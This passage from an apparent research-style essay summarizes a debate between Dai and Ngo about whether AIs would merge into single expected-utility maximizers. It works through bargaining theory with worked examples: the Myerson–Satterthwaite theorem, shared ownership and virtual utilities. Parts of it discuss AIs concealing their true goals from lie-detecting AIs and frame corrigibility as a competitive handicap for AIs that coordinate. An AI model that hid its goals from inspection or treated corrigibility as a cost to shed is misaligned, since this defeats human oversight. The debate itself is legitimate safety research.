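Dai replied that the two sides would need to establish each other's real utility functions, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained, and that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubts this, because as the AIs trying to detect lies become more intelligent, so do the AIs hiding them. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable doesn't settle what it wants now, because a sincere change of goals is hard to distinguish from better concealment. Another participant suggested that AIs might develop ways to open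 their internals to inspection if the other side does the same. He compared this to the Cold War, when each superpower left some of the other's spies alone so that they could report that no attack was under way.

### What private information costs

Economists have studied what agents can achieve when nobody can inspect anyone else's preferences. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer of a single object. Each knows only their own valuation, and the valuations are independent. If either of them might turn out to value the object more, no trading rule can meet all of these conditions:

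- Both do best by reporting honestly.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidizes the trade.
- The object always ends up with whoever values it more.

Suppose Ana owns a piano that Ben might buy, and that each of their valuations is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120. If the piano always goes to whoever values it more, their average gain from trade is $20. Both would have reason to report honestly if Ben paid Ana's reported valuation and Ana received Ben's, because neither could improve their own price by lying. But each would receive the whole gain from the trade, so an outsider would have to add $20 on average, and no other honest and efficient rule needs a smaller subsidy. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that, in general, an honest rule has to reward both agents for what they know, and the gains from trade do not cover both rewards.

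Without a subsidy, the rule with the highest average gain lets them trade only if Ben values the piano at least $30 more than Ana does. Their average gain falls to about $17. They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if Ben's is higher. In one equilibrium, Ana raises her price and Ben lowers his just enough to rule out trades that would gain less than $30.

The theorem assumes that agents can pay each other and that their utility rises in step with money. It also depends on Ana owning the piano. In 1987, the economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners who own an object in roughly equal shares can have an honest and efficient rule. A partner who doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling has less reason to exaggerate in either direction. So if Ana and Ben could pay each other, inheriting the painting jointly would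 put them in a better position than an ordinary buyer and seller. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the models of sole and shared ownership to negotiations over two assets.

### Weighted sums of virtual utilities

Honest procedures lose some efficiency, but in the 1980s Myerson showed that the best of them still maximize a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, once we adjust those utilities for the incentive to lie.

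An example from Manea and Maskin (2020) shows how the adjustment works. A seller has no use for an object and wants to maximize revenue. The buyer is equally likely to value it at 3 or at 7. A price of 7 brings in 3.5 on average and a price of 3 brings in 3, so the seller asks for 7, and a buyer who values the object at 3 doesn't get it. If the higher valuation were 5, a price of 5 would bring in only 2.5 on average, so the seller would ask for 3 and always sell.

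A buyer who values the object at 3 gets it if the other possible valuation is 5, but not if it is 7. Selling at 3 would let a buyer who values the object at 7 pose as the lower-valuation buyer and save 4. The two valuations are equally likely, so the seller subtracts the full 4 from 3, which gives a virtual valuation of −1. This is less than the object is worth to the seller, so there is no sale. If the higher valuation is 5, the virtual valuation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the sale goes ahead.

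Myerson's general argument resembles the one about supporting weights. Suppose each agent has one of finitely many possible utility functions, called types. If honesty is each agent's best choice under two rules, it is also best under a coin toss between them, because expected utilities average. The set of such rules is therefore convex, and any efficient rule in it maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities, with a separate weight for each type. At the maximum, each condition that stops one type from posing as another has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the sum would rise if we relaxed the condition slightly. We can add the conditions to the sum, weighted by their multipliers, instead of imposing them separately. For every combination of types, the rule then chooses an outcome with the highest sum of virtual utilities, which are the weighted utilities corrected by the multipliers.

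In the piano example, Ben's virtual valuation is his real valuation minus a third of the difference between it and $120. Ana's is her real valuation plus a third of itself. The trade goes ahead when Ben's virtual valuation is at least as high as Ana's, which is equivalent to the $30 rule.

This restores much of the case for a single maximizer. If Alice and Bob cannot read each other's minds but can build a successor together, they can design it to ask each of them for their type and then maximize the sum of their virtual utilities. For any fixed pair of answers, the successor ranks lotteries exactly as an expected-utility maximizer does, so private information alone is no reason to keep power divided.

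Such a successor would also remove the motive to become angrier about cake. An agent that changes its utility function and reports the new one gets the same outcome as an agent that keeps the old one and falsely reports the new one. If lying doesn't benefit the agent according to its old utility function, neither does the change. This holds only if the rule is already in place, because an agent that changes before the negotiations may still affect which rule the parties adopt.

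But virtual utilities differ from what the agents actually want. Once a buyer has refused to pay 7, the seller can infer that the object is worth 3 to the buyer, and both would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 3. If they can make that deal, a buyer who values the object at 7 will also refuse and wait for the lower price. The successor must therefore turn down a deal that both parties would now accept. This makes renegotiation a worse problem than it was for the van, where only one party wanted to reopen the agreement. The sum of virtual utilities also depends on types that nobody turned out to have, so it cannot serve as a fixed utility function that the successor takes from one problem to the next.

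To calculate the prices, the parties must also list the decisions their successor will face, the possible types, and their probabilities. Ngo's argument remains strong for agents who can't draw up such a list or can't enforce their agreement.

### Pressure to have simpler goals

Dai worries that once expected-utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents, including humans and AIs that share human values, will be tempted to become maximizers to join the winning coalition or defend themselves against it. They might do so before they understand what their utility functions should be. Compromises could then come to maximize expected utility because coalitions that did so had driven out the rest, even if agents had no better reason to prefer such compromises.

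In 2019, Dai drew a related conclusion in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. An AI is corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way, so this safety measure could make it less competitive. Dai also disputed the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that humans could rely on laws that robots also use to keep the peace among themselves, because AIs that can combine their utility functions would not need such laws.

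Ngo at first doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough for the worry to matter, but then found examples that support the worry. Companies can raise money and merge more easily because they come close to having a simple goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries because they treated each country's many interests as those of its ruling family. If a small council came to control advanced AI, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might hesitate to give its current leader so much power.

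Ngo thinks merging is easier in all these cases because others can read the agent's goals, whether or not the agent maximizes expected utility. A neural network could maximize expected utility and still be hard to merge with other agents if nobody could decipher its goals. Ngo hopes to find arrangements that offer the advantages of simple, readable goals without requiring agents to give up their more complicated ones.

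Dai asked why anyone should expect such arrangements to exist. Ngo answered that the universe is large enough to allow many deals that benefit everyone. He also argued that few existing agents want simpler goals, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in this way. He added that powerful agents might keep devoting some resources to the values of their weaker ancestors, to discourage conflict between generations. Another participant agreed that agents probably won't need to simplify their goals, but gave little weight to the size of the universe. An agent whose utility grows in proportion to its resources values the last galaxy as much as the first, so abundance does not make it more willing to share.
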